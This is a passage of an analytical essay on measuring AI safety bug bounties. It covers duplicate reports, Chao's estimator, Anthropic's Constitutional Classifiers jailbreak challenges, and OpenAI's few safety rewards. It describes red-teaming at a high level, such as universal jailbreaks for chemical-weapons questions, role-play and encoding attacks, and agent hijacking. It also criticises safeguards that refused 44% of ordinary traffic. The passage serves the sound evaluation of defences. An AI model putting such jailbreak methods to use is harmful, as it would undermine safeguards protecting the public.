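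The number of flaws a programme misses is the most important measure of whether it works, and the easiest to dispute. Anthropic said that government, private and internal testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks, though it accepted that narrower ones exist for every safeguard in the industry. SecurityWeek reported that when a researcher publicly claimed to have jailbroken the model, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Anthropic therefore doesn't count this as a miss, though the researcher presumably would.

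A host can reduce such disputes by applying its published win condition to outside claims and letting an adjudicator decide. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a shared severity scale. It would score a jailbreak on how much capability it adds, how broad the gain is, how easy it is to weaponise and how easy it is to discover. If several hosts adopted the scale, outsiders could compare how many serious flaws each had missed.

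### Estimating how many flaws remain

Duplicates cost a host money and time, but they also help it estimate how many flaws nobody has reported. If nearly every report describes something new, finders have probably seen only a small part of what is there. Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate the number of species in a forest from the animals they happen to catch. Many use a formula that the statistician Anne Chao published in 1984, known as Chao's estimator. For a bounty, the estimated total number of flaws is

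S + f1² / (2 × f2)

where S is the number of distinct flaws reported, f1 is the number that exactly one finder reported, and f2 is the number that exactly two reported.

Suppose finders have reported 60 flaws, of which 40 were each reported by one person and 10 by two people. The estimate is 60 + 40² / (2 × 10) = 140 flaws in total, which suggests that about 80 remain unreported.

Now suppose that sybils duplicate ten of the 40 single reports. The host still has 60 reported flaws, but f1 falls to 30 and f2 rises to 20, so the estimate is 60 + 900 / 40 = 82.5. The number of unreported flaws appears to have dropped from 80 to about 22, although no more flaws have been found or fixed. Collusion also lowers the estimate, while other behaviour raises it.

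| What happens | S | f1 | f2 | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone reports honestly | 60 | 40 | 10 | 140 |
| Sybils copy ten single reports | 60 | 30 | 20 | 82.5 |
| Finders split ten single reports in two, and triage misses it | 70 | 50 | 10 | 195 |
| Five second finders don't file | 60 | 45 | 5 | 262.5 |

The last case is likely when the host pays only the first report, because someone who suspects a flaw is already known has little reason to file. If five reports are missing, the estimate nearly doubles. The host can limit the number of missing reports by crediting later finders on the original report.

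Chao's estimator assumes that finders search independently, that the set of flaws stays the same while they search, and that the host groups duplicates correctly. It can still be used when some flaws are harder to find than others, but the result is then closer to a minimum than a best guess.

Jailbreaks fit none of these assumptions well. Finders who read the same article or run the same tool produce extra duplicates, which makes the estimate too low. If the host fixes a flaw a day after the first report, nobody else can find it, which raises f1 and makes the estimate too high. The estimate depends even more on what counts as one flaw. Suppose six different people had filed the six role-play and encoding reports from the earlier example. Under the wording test, there are five flaws, four of them reported only once, and the estimate is 13. Under the same-fix test, there are two flaws, both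 reported more than once, and the estimate is 2.

The formula also can't account for jailbreaks that no participant could find but a well-funded attacker could. A host should therefore give more weight to changes in the estimate than to its level, and use the same duplicate test and a single model version each time. It should also calculate the figure both with suspicious accounts merged and with them separate. In the example, publishing both 82.5 and 140 would be more honest than choosing one.

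An independent search can help estimate what share of the flaws the programme has found. Suppose the programme has found 60 flaws, and an outside team that hasn't seen the reports finds 20, including 12 of those 60. Since 12 is 60% of 20, the programme has apparently found 60% of all the flaws, which suggests a total of 100. Second accounts can't distort this figure, because each flaw counts once however many accounts report it. But both groups will tend to find the easy flaws, so the true total is probably higher.

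### What an unclaimed prize shows

An unclaimed prize may mean that hardly anyone tried to win it, even if the host presents it as evidence of a robust model. Suppose finders need an average of 1,000 combined hours to discover a universal jailbreak, and discoveries come at random. The chance that nobody finds one in T combined hours is e^(−T/1,000). After 100 hours, that chance is 90%, so the lack of a winner is almost no evidence of robustness. The chance falls to 5% after 3,000 hours, and having no winner by then is reasonable evidence that the average is more than 1,000 hours.

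The host should publish the number of participants and how their hours were distributed, as well as the total hours. If a jailbreak takes one skilled person 30 hours to develop, a thousand people who each try for three hours may never produce it, despite spending 3,000 hours in total. The number of attempts helps to show whether people searched by hand or with scripts. Readers also need to know the reward, since $500 for 30 hours of work is about $17 an hour even if success is certain.

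Anthropic's 2024 bounty is unusually well documented. According to Sharma and colleagues, 800 people applied, the company invited 405, and 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and were blocked at least three times. Nobody found a universal jailbreak. However, the safeguards would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude, which few customers would have tolerated. A host should also publish the refusal rate for ordinary traffic, because a model that refuses nearly everything is easy to defend.

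Anthropic still paid out $95,000, almost all of it for partial results. Willison (2025) was disappointed that the company had made a single universal jailbreak the goal, since a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still have revealed worrying gaps. The published counts of partial successes partly address his concern, which would have remained if the company had announced only that nobody had won.

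### Anthropic's 2025 public challenge

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack Claude 3.5 Sonnet behind its Constitutional Classifiers. Participants had to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons, one level at a time. An automated grader checked each answer.

Anthropic offered no reward at first, and TechRadar's *Anthropic has a new security system* reported criticism that the company was crowdsourcing its security. On the third day, Anthropic announced $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

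Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work, an average of 11 hours each. Its chart also shows 339 people passing the first question, so the participant count may leave out people who tried and failed.

Nobody passed every level of Anthropic's jailbreak challenge in the first five days. On 9 February, Jan Leike of Anthropic announced that someone had passed them all but that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak, according to The Decoder (2025). Four days later, Anthropic reported that four entrants had passed every level and that one of them, a team of two, had used a universal jailbreak. If Anthropic had closed the challenge after five days, it could truthfully have announced that nobody had won.

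Anthropic classed another entrant's jailbreak as borderline because it fed the model parts of the last answer and needed substantial changes for some other questions. The other two entrants each used several jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Anthropic paid all four entrants a total of $55,000, $25,000 more than it had promised.

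VentureBeat reported a bug in the challenge's interface that let people advance without a jailbreak. The grader also refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic later calculated that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different result if it had rerun the grader. Most people tried again, and the company regraded the submissions of two people who had stopped one level short.

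Participants faced easier conditions than a real attacker would. They learned at once from the grader whether an answer was good enough, while an attacker would have to test the instructions in practice. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas it could normally investigate suspicious accounts and block a new technique.

### What later tests found

Cunningham and colleagues published results for four versions of the safeguards. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it passed more than five of eight questions at the usual 50% mark. Because people tested some versions far more than others, the main measure was high-risk jailbreaks per attempt.

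| Version | High-risk jailbreaks | Attempts | Per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 |
| One classifier that reads both sides of the chat | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 |
| A cheap first check, then a stronger one | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 |
| Production version | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 |

The trend is encouraging, but the counts are small. If the production version had been no better than the first, the chance of finding at most one high-risk jailbreak in 198,000 attempts would have been about 12%. For the last two versions, Anthropic also raised the top reward to $35,000, replaced half the questions and paid less for narrow jailbreaks, so the rates don't reflect the safeguards alone.

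Four of the jailbreaks got the first version to answer all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work by their finders' own estimates. Only one got the second version to do so, and it took 100 hours. No bounty participant found a jailbreak that got the third version to answer every question in full detail. But experts outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for it, with considerable effort and automated tools. The bounty results alone would have made that version look safer than it was.

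According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for the production version after more than 1,700 hours of testing. That version refused only 0.05% of traffic, so this result is more meaningful than the 2024 result.

Results like these can take months to appear. When Anthropic closed its May 2025 bounty on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it announced a follow-up bounty but didn't say how many people had taken part or how many jailbreaks they had found. The first row of the table covers the same model, so it probably includes that bounty, but Cunningham and colleagues didn't publish those figures until January 2026.

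Large public contests provide more data about attempts than about distinct flaws. Gray Swan (2024) reported that 631 people made 100,000 attempts on 25 models in its first championship, submitted 10,000 jailbreaks and shared $40,000. The share of attempts that people submitted in that contest (10%) isn't comparable with the share that succeeded in the spring 2025 contest (3.4%), because a submission isn't necessarily a success and the 2025 contest was about AI agents. The difference therefore doesn't show that models had become three times as robust. Counting distinct techniques in each contest, with the same duplicate test, would give a better comparison.

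### Why OpenAI has rewarded so few safety reports

Much less is public about OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty. The count of six rewards in *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* may be out of date, because the essay describes OpenAI's biology programme as it stood before July 2026. The average reward over a recent three-month period was $250, which is the minimum payout, so every reward in that period must have been $250.

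The essay dates the programme's start to July 2025, but OpenAI announced it on 25 March 2026. The difference matters because six rewards in a year would be a much poorer result than six in at most 15 weeks.

Even over the shorter period, six rewards in 15 weeks (0.4 a week) looks slow beside OpenAI's security bounty, which rewarded about four reports a week in the year from March 2025. Its total rose from 209 rewarded reports by that month, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max*, to 409 a year later, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. Quinn, in *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*, put the security programme's recent average payout at about $591.

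The security bounty covers more familiar flaws, and finders have had three years to learn its rules. But by mid-June 2023, about two months after it opened, more than 4,500 researchers had already signed up and it had accepted 50 reports, according to The Record's *ChatGPT’s maker has over 4,500 hackers looking for bugs*. The same figures for the safety programme would show whether people are searching and finding nothing, or not searching at all.

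The essay favours robust systems as the explanation over low awareness or narrow rules. Low rewards and the transfer of reports to the security programme are also possible. Each explanation would leave different evidence in OpenAI's records.

| Explanation | What the records would show |
|---|---|
| The products are robust | Skilled people spend many hours, and few of their attacks work when OpenAI reruns them |
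| Few people know about the programme | Few active finders, but a normal number of flaws per hour |
| The rewards are too low | Many sign-ups but little searching, which increases when OpenAI raises the rewards |
| OpenAI applies its rules narrowly | Many rejected reports that describe reproducible harm |
| The security programme gets the credit | Many valid reports that OpenAI transferred and paid for there |

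More than one of these explanations may be true. A $250 reward covers about three hours of Ana's time at $80 an hour, so low rewards alone could explain why few people search for difficult flaws. The rules could also exclude many attacks, since one that hijacks an agent 40% of the time falls below OpenAI's usual 50% threshold.

OpenAI could publish the numbers of active finders, hours, reports and transfers, and the reasons for its rejections, without revealing any technique. The essay also recommends giving examples of accepted and rejected reports. To test whether it is applying its rules too narrowly, OpenAI could have an outside adjudicator recheck a random sample of rejections. If 10 out of 50 met the published rules, about 20% of its rejections would be wrong.

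Testing whether the products are robust requires a search that doesn't depend on the bounty's popularity. OpenAI could pay an experienced outside team by the hour for 500 hours to look for flaws that qualify under the programme's rules. If the team found several serious ones, OpenAI could no longer attribute the small number of rewards to robust products. If it found none, that explanation, which the essay favours, would become much more convincing.
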